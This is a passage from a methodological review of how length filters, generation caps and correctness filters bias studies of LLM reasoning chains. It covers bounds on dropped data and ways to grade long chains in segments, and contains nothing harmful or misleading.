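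A strict rule discards many more problems when several chains are sampled per problem. With eight chains from each of twelve models, all 96 chains have to pass. If each has a 1% chance of exceeding the limit, independently of the others, 38% of problems are kept. Real losses would be smaller because long chains tend to come from the same problems, but a researcher may still prefer a looser rule, such as requiring most of each model's chains to pass.

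*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports how many prompts remain after each filter for each of five models on each dataset. On MATH-500, between 370 and 479 prompts pass the "reasoning complete" filter, depending on the model, and between 295 and 397 also pass the "reasoning necessary" filter. These counts don't show how many prompts pass both filters for all five models, which could be anywhere from none to 295. A study that compares models on a common set of prompts should therefore also report the size of that set.

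### Adding a correctness filter

A correctness filter, which keeps only chains with the right final answer, makes some labels easier to define. In a correct chain, the first answer step is also the first correct step, which removes the ambiguity in the *ConCISE* prompt. *ConCISE* applies this filter to its 1,000 validation chains but doesn't describe one for its 340 evaluation problems, so the ambiguity may affect some evaluation labels.

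The filter also lets researchers give the judge the answer to look for. In *ShorterBetter*, Yi, Wang and Li (2025) trained models to write shorter chains and measured how much text came after the correct answer first appeared. They analysed only problems that both models in the comparison had solved. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, received the problem, the correct answer and the chain, and had to copy out the first sentence that reached the answer. A program can search the chain for that sentence, so the judge doesn't need to count steps.

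Yi and colleagues used a judge because long chains are hard for people to read. Qiao and colleagues didn't trust the judge on some long chains, so they used people for those. Yi and colleagues don't report a length limit for their judge or its accuracy. On AMC and Olympiad, two of their four problem sets, the original 7B model's responses average 7,414 and 7,762 tokens. The correct responses are probably shorter, but many may still exceed the limit in *ConCISE*.

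A correctness filter also tends to remove long chains. In a separate experiment, Yi and colleagues sampled ten responses to each of 150 problems and kept the problems that had both right and wrong responses. For the same problem, wrong responses were longer than right ones by an average of 5,541 tokens for a 1.5B model and 5,910 for a 7B model.

The correctness and length filters overlap, so the number of chains each one appears to remove depends on which is applied first. Suppose that out of 1,000 chains, 300 have wrong answers and 250 exceed the length limit, with 200 chains in both groups. If the correctness filter comes first, it removes 300 chains and the length filter removes 50. If the length filter comes first, it removes 250 and the correctness filter removes 100. In both cases 650 remain, but the length filter appears to remove five times as many chains when it comes first. Reporting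 how many chains fail both filters avoids this problem.

A correctness filter is a poor choice if the goal is to find the errors that lead to wrong answers, because it removes most of the relevant chains.

### Cutting chains off

Unlike a length filter, a cap on generation keeps long chains in the dataset but cuts them off. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, present RMCB, a benchmark of 347,496 chains from six models. They capped responses at 4,096 tokens, citing reproducibility. GPT-5-nano then labelled each part of a chain by whether its intermediate result matched the correct answer. If the cap stops a chain before it reaches an answer, these labels can make it look as if the reasoning failed.

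Khanmohammadi and colleagues also excluded about 6.5% of outputs, mainly because they were empty or stuck in repetition. The paper's counts for each model show that this share varied widely. Of 51,951 test problems, 50,792 remain for QwQ-32B, a loss of 2%, but only 44,409 remain for Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning, a loss of 15%.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends checking the truncation rate, the share of outputs that stop because they reach the cap. In one of its tests, a cap of 256 tokens cut off 59.2% of outputs, while one of 1,024 cut off 0.2%. A low score under the smaller cap would be a poor measure of the model's ability.

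Truncation can also affect one group in a comparison more than another. *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026) describes a pilot in which the cap cut off 50% to 53% of answers when the model received extra context, but 38.6% when it didn't. The researchers discarded the pilot. In one condition, accuracy was 63.6% overall and 82.9% among complete answers. The higher figure isn't a fair estimate either, because the complete answers probably came from easier problems. Raising the cap reduced truncation from 80% to 50% and then to 31%, which suggests the hardest problems kept reaching the cap.

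The judge's output can also hit a length limit. In the same study, one judge reached its limit in 63.3% of 2,000 responses, but a program could still extract a verdict from them, so checking only for missing verdicts would not have revealed the problem. Model providers usually return a code showing why the output stopped, and the check should include this code.

Some researchers shorten what the judge reads instead of dropping the item. They can test whether this affects the verdicts by grading a labelled sample again with the full text. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) runs this test on 120 agent records. Removing the length limits changed 8 verdicts for one version of the judge and 5 for another, so truncation probably wasn't the main cause of their errors. The original prompt described the record as complete, although parts could be missing. A prompt for shortened text should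 mark where the cuts are, since a judge may otherwise mistake a missing step for an error.

### Limits set for other reasons

Many length limits are set to save work or improve training data, so they aren't evidence of where a judge becomes unreliable, even when the numbers look similar.

*Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026), a study of programming tasks, excludes chains over 3,000 tokens from one stage to keep the work manageable for human annotators. The 104 chains in that stage still contained 3,943 segments. The sample included short, medium and long chains for each model and task, but even the long ones had at most 3,000 tokens.

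Long chains also take longer to judge. In *TRACES* (2026), a paper on stopping reasoning early, GPT-4o-mini took about 0.85 seconds to label each step. For one generator, labelling 90 AIME chains, which averaged 469 steps each, took about ten hours, roughly as long as labelling 3,000 GSM8K chains.

Computer memory can limit chain length without setting a fixed cutoff. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), which studies how individual steps affect a model's answer, allows 16,384 tokens and records whether each chain finished. It also excludes chains if analyzing them runs out of memory. A laboratory with more memory could keep some of these chains, so a paper that uses such a rule should report the longest chain that fit and the number that did not.

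In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a study of failed agent records, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) dropped seven records over 200,000 characters, on the grounds that no person or model reads that much in one pass. This removed only 3% of the 203 records, but six of the seven came from a group of 19 called MAD, which lost almost a third of its records. Wang, Wen and colleagues state that the cap skews MAD towards short records, and they draw no comparisons from that group.

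Their cap also doesn't mark where labels become unreliable. Claude labelled the step where each failure began, and the researchers compared its labels with the decisive mistakes that people had marked in another group of records, Who&When. The two labels were within one step on 66% of the shorter records, which had a median of 9 steps, but on only 45% of the longer ones, which had a median of 33. Length may not be the cause, because the shorter and longer records came from different systems and the two labels have slightly different definitions. Still, agreement was much lower on the longer records, even though they were well within the length the researchers considered readable.

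Length limits on training data are usually meant to remove bad examples. In *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025) keep responses of 200 to 8,000 tokens, after manual checks showed that responses near the maximum length often contained logical errors, calculation mistakes and shortcuts that don't work in general. The upper limit is also just below the 8,192 tokens their training setup could accept. Sun and colleagues call the procedure "truncation" but describe it as filtering, so it is unclear whether they dropped the long responses or shortened them.

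*Roller* (2026), which collects agent records for training, shows that the choice between filtering whole records and filtering individual messages can matter more than the length limit. An earlier model trained on the raw records used up its token budget on reasoning in 14 of 20 test tasks and returned nothing useful. Runaway reasoning appeared in only 3.4% of messages but in 75.5% of records, so dropping every affected record would have removed most of the data. *Roller* instead blanked out the reasoning in individual messages that exceeded a threshold.

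A limit may also apply to each labelled part of a chain rather than to the whole chain. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, study how a model's internal activity differs between operations such as recalling a formula and doing arithmetic. They kept 500 to 700 correct responses for each model and dataset, had GPT-5 label spans of text, and excluded spans over 300 tokens. For spans over 50 tokens, they used only a 50-token window around the point where the model was least certain of the next token. A very long chain can pass this filter if its spans are short.

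Jeong and colleagues compared GPT-5's labels with people's on 84 spans, and GPT-5 matched the majority label on 64 (76%). That figure measures overall agreement, not the effect of the 300-token limit. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to label individual sentences and clauses with the whole chain available. It set no maximum segment length, and the longest segment had 125 tokens, so a 300-token limit would have removed nothing.

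| Study | Limit | What it applies to | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiao and colleagues | 3,000 or 5,000 tokens | Chains, or all chains for a problem | Label quality |
| Yi and colleagues | None described for the judge | Chains | |
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues | 4,096 tokens | Generation | Reproducibility |
| *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* | 3,000 tokens | Chains | Human workload |
| *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* | 16,384 tokens, and available memory | Generation and analysis | Computing resources |
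| Wang, Wen and colleagues | 200,000 characters | Agent records | Too long to read in one pass |
| Sun and colleagues | 200–8,000 tokens | Training responses | Quality of training data |
| *Roller* | 2,000 or 12,000 characters | Reasoning in single messages | Quality of training data |
| Jeong and colleagues | 300 tokens | Labelled spans | None given with the rule |

### What a paper should report

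A paper that uses a length limit should report:

- The limit, the tokenizer, and which parts of the response count towards it.
- The reason for the limit. If the reason is label quality, the paper should give the judge's accuracy on both sides of the limit and the number of chains behind each figure.
- Whether the filter drops chains or whole problems, and which models have to pass.
- Any cap on generation or on the judge's input or output, with the truncation rate for each model and condition.
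- The number of items each filter removed, broken down by model and dataset, and the overlap between filters.
- How the dropped items differ from the kept ones, at least in length, difficulty and share of correct answers.

The counts can be brief. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) compares models with people who thought aloud while solving problems. It excludes 19 of 1,365 human transcripts, 13 because they had three words or fewer and 6 because they weren't in English. An invented example for a length limit could look like this:

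| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chains generated, one per problem | 500 | 500 |
| Cut off by the generation cap | 10 | 40 |
| Finished, but over the length limit | 40 | 110 |
| Within the limit, but wrong | 50 | 60 |
| Chains left to label | 400 | 290 |
| Problems left for both models | 260 | 260 |

This table shows that the length limit alone removed 10% of Model A's chains and 30% of Model B's, and that the two models can be compared directly on just over half of the original problems.

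## What the filter does to the conclusions

Long chains come disproportionately from hard problems and failed attempts, so filtering them out usually leaves a dataset with a larger share of easy problems and successes. If the methods being compared produce chains of different lengths, the filter can also favour one method over another.

### Length, difficulty and failure

Problems with longer written solutions tend to be harder for models. Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy (2026), in *Too long; didn't solve*, gave five models five attempts each at 607 new competition-style problems, each with an expert-written solution. Solution length and failure rate had a Spearman correlation of 0.32 (this measure compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1). In their regression, doubling the solution length was associated with a failure rate about 9.5 points higher. They describe the link as modest and don't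 claim that length causes failure. Solution length also depends on how the expert writes, and problems were included only if strong models failed to solve them, so the correlation may differ on ordinary problems.

Reasoning chains show a pattern similar to that of reference solutions. In *MolecularIQ*, Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues (2026) tested 38 open-weight models on 5,111 questions about the structure of molecules. For each of the ten best models, wrong responses were longer on average than right ones. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports that, for both models it tests, wrong responses on the MATH dataset average more than 6,000 tokens and right ones fewer than 3,000. A limit of 5,000 tokens falls between those averages, so it would remove a far larger share of the wrong responses than of the right ones.

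Some of this pattern comes from chains that hit the generation cap. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, capped a small DeepSeek model at 4,096 tokens and found that accuracy fell by 9.1 points for every extra 512 tokens, but by only 2.4 points among chains that finished on their own. The cap doesn't explain all of it. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) finds that wrong responses are longer in nearly all the models it examines, even at lengths well below the maximum.

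Difficulty isn't the whole explanation either. Yi and colleagues found that wrong chains are often longer than right ones for the same problem. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025), Feng, Kempe and colleagues sampled 16 chains per question from ten models and compared each chain with the average for its question. For most models, shorter chains were more often right, particularly on harder mathematics. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) finds the relationship mainly on questions a model can solve some of the time, where accuracy peaks near or slightly below the average length of a correct response. Length makes little difference on very easy or very hard questions.

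Early mistakes may explain why failed chains run long. *Re²* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model continued from the first 20% of each wrong response. For most of these responses, accuracy was already much lower than when the model started afresh. Feng and colleagues found that removing abandoned attempts from wrong chains substantially raised accuracy, which suggests that a failed attempt influences what the model writes afterwards.

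Accuracy can fall as chains get longer even when further reasoning improves the answers. Zhou, Rong and Lin stopped chains at regular intervals and forced an answer each time. For a 7B model, accuracy among the chains still running fell by 4.4 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The chains that kept running improved by 20.0 points over that range, but the chains that finished early were mostly right, and losing them lowered the average by 24.4 points. A length filter makes the opposite selection, keeping the chains that finish early and discarding the rest.

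*KAIO* (Son, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also provides evidence against a general link between length and failure. It tested 17 models on 44 difficult mathematics problems in Korean and, for most models, found no statistically detectable difference in length between right and wrong responses. Two models wrote more when they were right. GPT-5 averaged 8,807 tokens for right answers and 5,532 for wrong ones, and Qwen3-32B averaged 10,931 and 6,570. With so few problems, the study could easily miss a moderate difference, and Qwen3-32B got fewer than 15% right, so its average for right answers rests on about 20 responses at most. Still, a length filter on GPT-5's responses here would probably remove more right answers than wrong ones.

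A chain can also be long because the model is wordy. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, forced models that reason about images to answer after each step of their chains. Many questions needed little or no written reasoning, even on benchmarks with long chains. A researcher therefore can't assume that the dropped chains come from harder questions or are more often wrong, and should compare accuracy on the kept and dropped chains. That comparison uses only the final answers, so the judge's weakness on long chains doesn't affect it.

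Filtering can also distort the judge's measured accuracy. Medical researchers call a similar problem spectrum bias, in which a diagnostic test looks better in a study of clear-cut cases than among the patients doctors usually see. Suppose a judge catches 90% of errors in short chains and 60% in long ones. Testing it only on short chains would give 90%, which is right for the filtered set but too high for the original dataset.

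### When the methods change chain length

Filtering by length creates a further problem for studies of methods that shorten reasoning, because those methods change the length of the chains. Statisticians call length a post-treatment variable in such studies. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the rule of thumb that researchers estimating a treatment's effect shouldn't select or adjust on such a variable. Otherwise they compare different kinds of cases. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) gives the example of studying how education affects wages using only people with jobs, when education also affects who has a job.

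A medical example in *Defining and Estimating Intervention Effects for Groups* shows how this can mislead. Aggressive treatment prevents kidney failure in some patients, and those who develop it despite treatment are the sickest in the study. Among patients who develop kidney failure, 30% of those who received the treatment have a heart attack, compared with 24% of those who did not, so the treatment appears to raise the risk by 6 percentage points.

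The same thing can happen when a researcher drops individual chains over a limit. Suppose methods A and B both leave 10 reflection steps per chain on 340 easy problems. On 100 harder problems, A leaves 30 and B leaves 50, and only A's chains are short enough to pass. After filtering, A averages 14.5 reflection steps and B averages 10. A looks worse, although it did as well as B on the easy problems and better on the hard ones.

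Wrong answers can enter the filtered set in the same way. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports that its training for brevity shortens both right and wrong responses. A method that shortens responses more may therefore bring more of its failed chains under a fixed length limit.

Qiao and colleagues avoid this mismatch by keeping only problems on which all twelve models' chains pass the filter, so the models are compared on the same problems. *Causal Inference* (2017) discusses a related approach called principal stratification, which groups cases by how the post-treatment variable would turn out under each treatment. In medicine, a patient usually receives only one treatment, so researchers can't directly observe which group the patient belongs to. Here every problem goes to every model, so Qiao and colleagues can see which problems produce short chains from all twelve.

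One weakness of the common set is that the model with the longest chains has the most influence over which problems remain. In *ConCISE*, the twelve models' averages on MATH-500 range from 1,765 tokens for one 7B model to 3,857 for one 1.5B model. The 1.5B model's long chains may have removed many problems from comparisons that involve only 7B models.

A problem near the limit may also pass by chance if a model writes an unusually short chain, which probably contains fewer reflections than usual. Reflections add to a chain's length, so the limit also restricts the number of reflections, which is the quantity under study. At about 34 tokens per step, a 5,000-token chain has room for about 150 steps, so the filter excludes the most extreme cases of repeated checking.

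A researcher can improve the filter by choosing problems by the length of the original model's chains, before any method has shortened them. The methods then can't affect which problems are in the set. Some of the chains the methods produce may still exceed the limit, and the researcher would have to label those another way or report them as missing.

### How a filter can reverse a result

A fair comparison on the common set can still lead to the wrong conclusion about the whole benchmark. In this invented example, the filter keeps 340 of 500 problems, as in *ConCISE*.

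| | Reflection steps, method A | Reflection steps, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 340 short problems | 10 | 12 |
| 160 long problems | 60 | 40 |
| All 500 problems | 26.0 | 21.0 |

On the filtered set, A leaves 2 fewer steps per problem than B, but over all 500 problems B leaves 5 fewer. The result reverses if A leaves more than about 4.3 steps more than B on each long problem, because 340 × 2 / 160 = 4.25. That could easily happen if A removes brief checks and B stops long stretches of doubt.

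A researcher can calculate how much the missing problems could matter. If a share k of the items remains, and a share p of those have some property, then the share in the full set lies between

kp and kp + (1 − k)

Suppose the filter keeps 68% of the items, and 80% of those have a given property. The share in the full set is then between 54.4%, if none of the dropped items have the property, and 86.4%, if they all do. The width of this range always equals the share of items dropped.

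| Items dropped | Possible share in the full set, if 80% of kept items have the property |
|---|---|
| 5% | 76–81% |
| 10% | 72–82% |
| 32% | 54.4–86.4% |
| 50% | 40–90% |

Comparisons between methods are even less certain. Suppose the filter drops 32% of items, and 80% of the kept items have the property under method A and 70% under method B. A's lead on the full set could then be anywhere from −25 to +39 points. With these rates, A is certain to lead only if the filter drops fewer than about 9% of items. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (2023) derives worst-case bounds for a related problem in survey experiments and concludes that the data give only limited information without further assumptions.

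Reasonable assumptions about the dropped items can narrow the range. For example, if between 50% and 90% of them have the property, the range shrinks from 54.4–86.4% to 70.4–83.2%. These limits treat the judge's labels as correct and leave out sampling error.

Counts such as the number of reflection steps have no natural maximum, but a chain can't contain more reflection steps than total steps. A program can count the total steps in each dropped chain without a judge, which gives an upper limit for that chain. These limits will often be too loose to settle a comparison, but they would show whether the dropped chains could reverse it.

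### What a correctness filter hides

A correctness filter removes the chains in which rechecking failed to fix a wrong answer or changed a right answer to a wrong one. Removing either kind can distort conclusions about whether reflection is useful.

*REIN* (2026), a paper on reflection and declining to answer, compares a model's draft answers with its final answers after reflection. Reflection corrected 82 of 747 wrong drafts and made 22 of 2,454 right ones wrong. The table is based on the assumption that the other right drafts stayed right.

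| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong or withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Draft right | 2,432 | 22 |
| Draft wrong | 82 | 665 |

A correctness filter keeps only the first column, where 97% of the drafts were already right, so reflection looks almost entirely redundant. In the full data, 23% of the drafts were wrong and reflection repaired only 11% of those, which suggests that it was needed but weak. A reader of the filtered data would also conclude that reflection never does harm, because the filter removes the 22 answers that reflection spoiled.

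The definition of the first answer step makes reflection look even more redundant. In a correct chain, that step already contains the right answer. Any reflection that corrected a mistake before then isn't counted as reflection after the first answer step. Later reflection can't improve the answer unless the chain moves away from the right answer and then returns to it.

Zhou, Rong and Lin show how to avoid selecting chains by their endings. They found 379 chains in which a 1.5B model had the right answer at an early checkpoint, whether or not the chain eventually ended right. They then had the model write four new continuations from each checkpoint. On average, continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. The loss was concentrated in a few checkpoints. From the 12 whose original chains had ended wrong, the model kept the right answer in only 47.9% of new continuations, compared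 with 98.0% from the others. Filtering out chains that originally ended wrong would remove those 12 and reduce the measured loss from 3.6 percentage points to 2.0.

Other studies find larger losses. Caldarella and colleagues report that, depending on the model, 3.9% to 7.8% of chains on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, reached the right answer but ended with a wrong one. A correctness filter would remove all such chains. The researchers made the model answer after every step, which gave it many chances to be right by luck. But they found such chains more often on open-ended questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), the opposite of what lucky guesses alone would produce.

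*Know When to Stop* (2026) describes two chains on AIME 2025 problems in which the model found the right answer, moved away from it and ran out of tokens without giving a final answer. These are clear examples of harmful reflection, but a study that kept only short, correct chains would exclude both, because they are long and have no correct final answer.

Right and wrong chains may also differ in how much they review earlier work. Feng and colleagues found that, for most models, review made up a larger share of the text in wrong chains than in right chains for the same question. Keeping only right chains would make these models seem to review less than they do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern on mathematics, so the filter would make it seem to review more than it does there.

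Without a correctness filter, reflection still looks largely redundant on average. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, used a judge to find every candidate answer in 3,427 chains from each of eight models. More than 90% of reflections repeated the previous answer. This includes reflections that repeated a wrong answer, most of which a correctness filter would remove. The final answer was only 1.4 to 3.5 points more accurate than the first, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

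The benchmarks differ in ways the average does not show. The table shows DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the 7B model in *ConCISE*, and Qwen3-8B. The last column is the share of tokens after the first candidate answer.

| Model | Benchmark | First answer right (%) | Final answer right (%) | Tokens after the first answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 85.2 | 90.8 | 25 |
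| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | 53.3 | 52.1 | 13 |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 92.2 | 97.4 | 48 |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 81.7 | 82.1 | 26 |

Both models spent about twice as large a share of their tokens on reflection after the first answer on the easier benchmark as on the harder one. A length filter that favours easy problems could therefore exaggerate how much of a typical chain comes after the first answer. But reflection also improved accuracy more on the easier benchmark. The 7B model gained 5.6 points on MATH-500, so at least 6% of its correct chains there must have started with a wrong answer.

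When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, accuracy fell by 3.0 points on MATH-500 and 5.8 on AIME 2025. Part of the loss may come from stopping at the wrong place, because a small model detected the candidate answers. Even so, a researcher who tested early stopping only on problems with short chains could underestimate how much accuracy it loses on hard ones.

### What a filtered set can support

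The main results in *ConCISE* don't depend on either filter. Qiao and colleagues measured accuracy and total length on four complete benchmarks, and neither measure needs a judge. The table gives results for the 7B model with ordinary fine-tuning and with SimPO, which trains a model to prefer one response over another.

| Benchmark | Original accuracy (%) | Accuracy after fine-tuning (%) | Length after fine-tuning (% of original) | Accuracy after SimPO (%) | Length after SimPO (% of original) |
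|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.1 | 92.9 | 58 | 92.1 | 50 |
| MATH-500 | 90.8 | 92.0 | 58 | 91.0 | 50 |
| AIME 2024 | 54.2 | 52.1 | 72 | 48.3 | 57 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0 | 50.0 | 72 | 48.0 | 60 |

The claim that *ConCISE* shortens chains with little loss of accuracy is therefore well supported for ordinary fine-tuning. SimPO shortens chains more but loses more accuracy on the two harder benchmarks. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, though, so a difference of a few points could be due to chance. The comparison with OverThink depends slightly on the judge, which was also used to help prepare OverThink's training data.

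Qiao and colleagues also have unfiltered evidence that much of the reflection after an answer is unnecessary. They trained a version of the 7B model solely to stop earlier once it had an answer. On AIME 2024, its chains became 10% shorter and its accuracy stayed at 54.2%. On MATH-500, its chains became 31% shorter and its accuracy rose from 90.8% to 92.4%.

The explanation of why the method works relies more on filtered data. On the 1,000 short, correct chains, the model's measured confidence was low at the first answer step and rose to 0.93 by the fifth reflection. This supports the claim that models keep checking after they have become confident in a right answer, but it can't show whether confidence also rises after a wrong one. If it does, a rule that stops once confidence passes 0.5 would sometimes stop before the model could correct itself.

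If the judge is accurate enough, the reflection counts on the 340 common problems show only which method leaves fewer reflections on MATH-500 problems that all twelve models answer briefly. They don't establish the ranking on the other 160 problems, or on AIME. A claim about all of MATH-500 would need labels for some of the long chains, or a lead too large for the other 160 problems to reverse.

A filtered dataset can show that a behaviour exists, since one well-checked chain is enough for that. It can also support a comparison on the kind of problem it contains, provided the conclusion names that kind. For example, it could support the claim that method A left fewer reflections on problems where every model's chain was under 5,000 tokens. Claiming that method A leaves fewer reflections in general would require evidence about the dropped chains.

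## Grading long chains instead of dropping them

To say anything about the chains a length filter would drop, a researcher has to label at least some of them. They can give the judge less text at a time, ask it for fewer labels at once, give it more help, or leave part of the work to a program or to people. The right choice depends mostly on how much of the chain the judge needs to see to decide on a label.

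### Cutting the chain into segments

The simplest method is to split the chain into pieces and label each one separately. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* describes this in detail. It studies models that are supposed to translate a problem into a program and leave the solving to that program. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, marks the paragraphs in which the model solves the problem itself. The researchers worked in four steps:

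1. They cut each chain at blank lines into segments of at most 2,000 tokens, and cut inside a paragraph only if it was longer than that on its own.
2. They numbered the paragraphs in each segment, dividing those over about 700 characters.
3. They sent the judge the problem and one segment, and told it which segment this was and how many there were.
4. They collected one label per numbered piece and combined the results for the whole chain.

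The segment size was 2,000 tokens because the judge usually got stuck repeating itself on longer segments in the pilot described earlier. In the main run, 2,000 chains gave 14,027 segments, with up to 58 in a single chain, and the judge left only 0.5% of the numbered pieces without a label. A person who labelled 110 pieces without seeing the judge's answers agreed with it on 103.

Nobody checked the labels for complete chains, and a chain counted as positive if any piece in it did. The chains average 186 pieces, so a judge that wrongly flagged 1% of pieces, independently, would flag 85% of the chains that should have no flags. The share of text flagged is a safer measure than a yes or no for the whole chain. Stray errors probably didn't produce this study's main finding, since only 29 of the 1,699 positive chains had less than 2% of their text flagged.

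Segmenting takes little compute because the judge reads each part of the chain only once. A chain of 26,572 tokens, the average for DeepSeek in this study, needs about 14 requests. If the problem and instructions take 1,000 tokens, repeating them in every request increases the input by about half.

A second round of judging can also use only the flagged pieces. In the same study, a separate request showed the judge these pieces, with a mark wherever text was missing, and asked whether they contained a complete answer. The judge's answers matched the reference labels on 39 of 40 chains. The one miss came from a mistake in the first round that the second round could not correct.

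### Where to cut

*TRACES* lists four ways of dividing chains into steps and notes that researchers have no agreed definition of a step. Cutting at blank lines seems to be the most common method, but *Reasoning Jury* (2026) points out that a blank line can fall in the middle of a program, a derivation or a list of cases. Very short pieces are also a problem, so *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) merges any piece under 12 words with the step before it, and *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) sets a minimum of 200 characters.

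A language model could choose more sensible boundaries, but it may alter the text. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) asked models to divide whole chains into small reasoning steps, but the pieces often didn't match the original text, and some ran to more than 10,000 characters. The method now first cuts the chain at blank lines, but only where the text before the line ends with a full stop and the text after it starts with a capital letter. A model then divides each chunk further, and a program matches any altered pieces back to the original.

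*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) instructs its segmenting model to split the chain into pieces that reproduce it exactly when joined in order. The model may not comply, but a program can check by joining the pieces and comparing the result with the original. A safer method is to number the sentences in advance and have the model return only the numbers where new segments begin, because the model then doesn't copy the text and so can't alter it.

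### Errors that depend on distant steps

Suppose a chain shows at step 12 that *n* must be odd, then substitutes *n* = 6 at step 180. A judge given only the later segment may find the arithmetic correct and miss the error. It may also mark valid steps as errors. A proof by contradiction deliberately starts from a false assumption, and if that assumption is in an earlier segment, the judge sees false statements without the reason for them. Lee and colleagues' 1,260 chains contain 161 proofs by contradiction and 2,514 places where the model worked through alternative assumptions.

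A judge may also need later text to assess a step. *GPRM* (2026) describes detours that look like errors to a model reading forward but that later steps use and confirm. Other steps are wrong but have no effect on the answer. Lee and colleagues traced the faulty steps of reasoning models on mathematics and science problems and found that 79.6% had no link to the final answer, 6.0% fed into a right answer, and 14.4% led to a wrong one. A judge that sees only one segment may correctly call a step faulty but be unable to tell whether the error affected the answer.

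One remedy is to show the judge each step with only the earlier steps it relies on. Lee and colleagues did this by first having a model link each step to those earlier ones. This keeps the input short, because steps average only 1.3 to 2.0 such links. Finding the links is the weak point, as the best model reached an F1 of only 0.646 against human annotation, even though people had already divided the chains into steps. That score also requires the right type of link, so the model may be better at just finding the relevant steps. Still, if it misses one, a sound step can look unjustified to the judge. The method also needs at least one request per step, and chains from QwQ-32B on AIME average 456 steps.

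*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) does something similar for proofs. It rewrites a proof as a tree of smaller statements, each with its own proof, and checks them separately. For each statement, the judge receives the surrounding definitions and assumptions, a list of results it may take as true, and the proof to check. Because the judge takes earlier results as true, it should flag an error only where the error occurs, not in every later part that relies on it. But the rewriting has to be faithful, because if it repairs a gap in the original proof, the judge will approve an argument that the original doesn't contain.

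A judge should also have a verdict for steps it lacks the context to grade. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), an agent splits a proof into its smallest deductions and grades each one. It marks a deduction "verified" only if it can confirm every fact the deduction uses, and "flawed" only if it can point to a specific flaw. It marks the rest "open". A researcher could pass the open steps to people and report how common open steps are at each chain length.

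A grader can also check both the whole text and its parts. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) checks a complete proof, then its halves, then smaller pieces, and stops as soon as it finds an error. With *n* rounds, this takes at most 2ⁿ − 1 checks. In the paper's experiments, this method was the most efficient of three related ones. But because a single objection is enough to reject a proof, each added check raises the chance of rejecting a sound one. If each check has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, four rounds, with up to 15 checks, would reject 26% of sound proofs.

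### Showing the whole chain but asking about one part

A judge can also see the entire chain and label one part of it at a time. The best test of this comes from translation. In *Same evaluation, more tokens*, Domhan and Zhu (2025) had GPT-4o and two Claude 3.5 models mark errors in the same translations, presented as short segments, full documents and random groups of five documents. The three versions averaged 103, 507 and 2,713 tokens, counting the source text and translation together. Since the translations and their errors stayed the same, greater difficulty or a different share of errors can't explain the results. The comparisons of reasoning chains described earlier lack this control.

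The judges found fewer errors in the longer inputs, and the rankings of translation systems by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku agreed less with human rankings. One reason may be that the judges wrote too little. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error lists for full documents averaged about 300 tokens, but its lists for the separate segments of those documents totaled about 1,000. Domhan and Zhu note that 99% of ordinary chat responses are under 516 tokens, so models may have had little training in writing long lists of errors.

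They then gave the judge the full source and translation but asked about only one sentence per request. The number of errors found became much steadier across input lengths, especially for GPT-4o, and on long inputs the passages the judge marked overlapped more with those people had marked. Including sample annotations that matched the test text in length helped only slightly. Also asking for an overall quality score didn't stop the decline unless the judge worked sentence by sentence. The paper gives most of these results in charts, without exact figures.

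The result may not carry over fully to reasoning chains. Domhan and Zhu didn't separately test errors that depend on distant parts of a document. A judge that assesses one sentence at a time also can't report a missing sentence. In a mathematical argument, the equivalent is a case that the chain omits, so the researcher needs to ask separately what is missing.

*Routes of Reasoning* labels reasoning chains in this way. It gives one of six labels to each sentence or clause, which is typically 16 tokens long. Seeing the full chain helps even with these simple labels, because the same equation can be a new derivation, a recalled fact or a repeat of an earlier step.

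Labelling a chain part by part quickly becomes expensive because every request includes the whole chain. A chain of 13,574 tokens, the AIME average in *ConCISE*, has about 48 sections of the size used in DeltaBench. Labelling each section separately takes about 650,000 input tokens, and labelling each of the chain's 463 steps takes more than six million. Prompt caching reduces the cost by reusing the model's work on text that is identical at the start of each prompt, so the chain should come first and the part to be labelled last. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, the 48 requests cost about as much as 80,000 ordinary tokens.

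This method helps a judge that struggles to write many labels, but the judge still has to read a long input. If the input's length is the problem, grading segments separately works better for any label that doesn't depend on distant text.

### Scoring steps in sequence

Process reward models score one step at a time, so they can't miscount steps, and their F1 on DeltaBench stayed roughly level as chains got longer.

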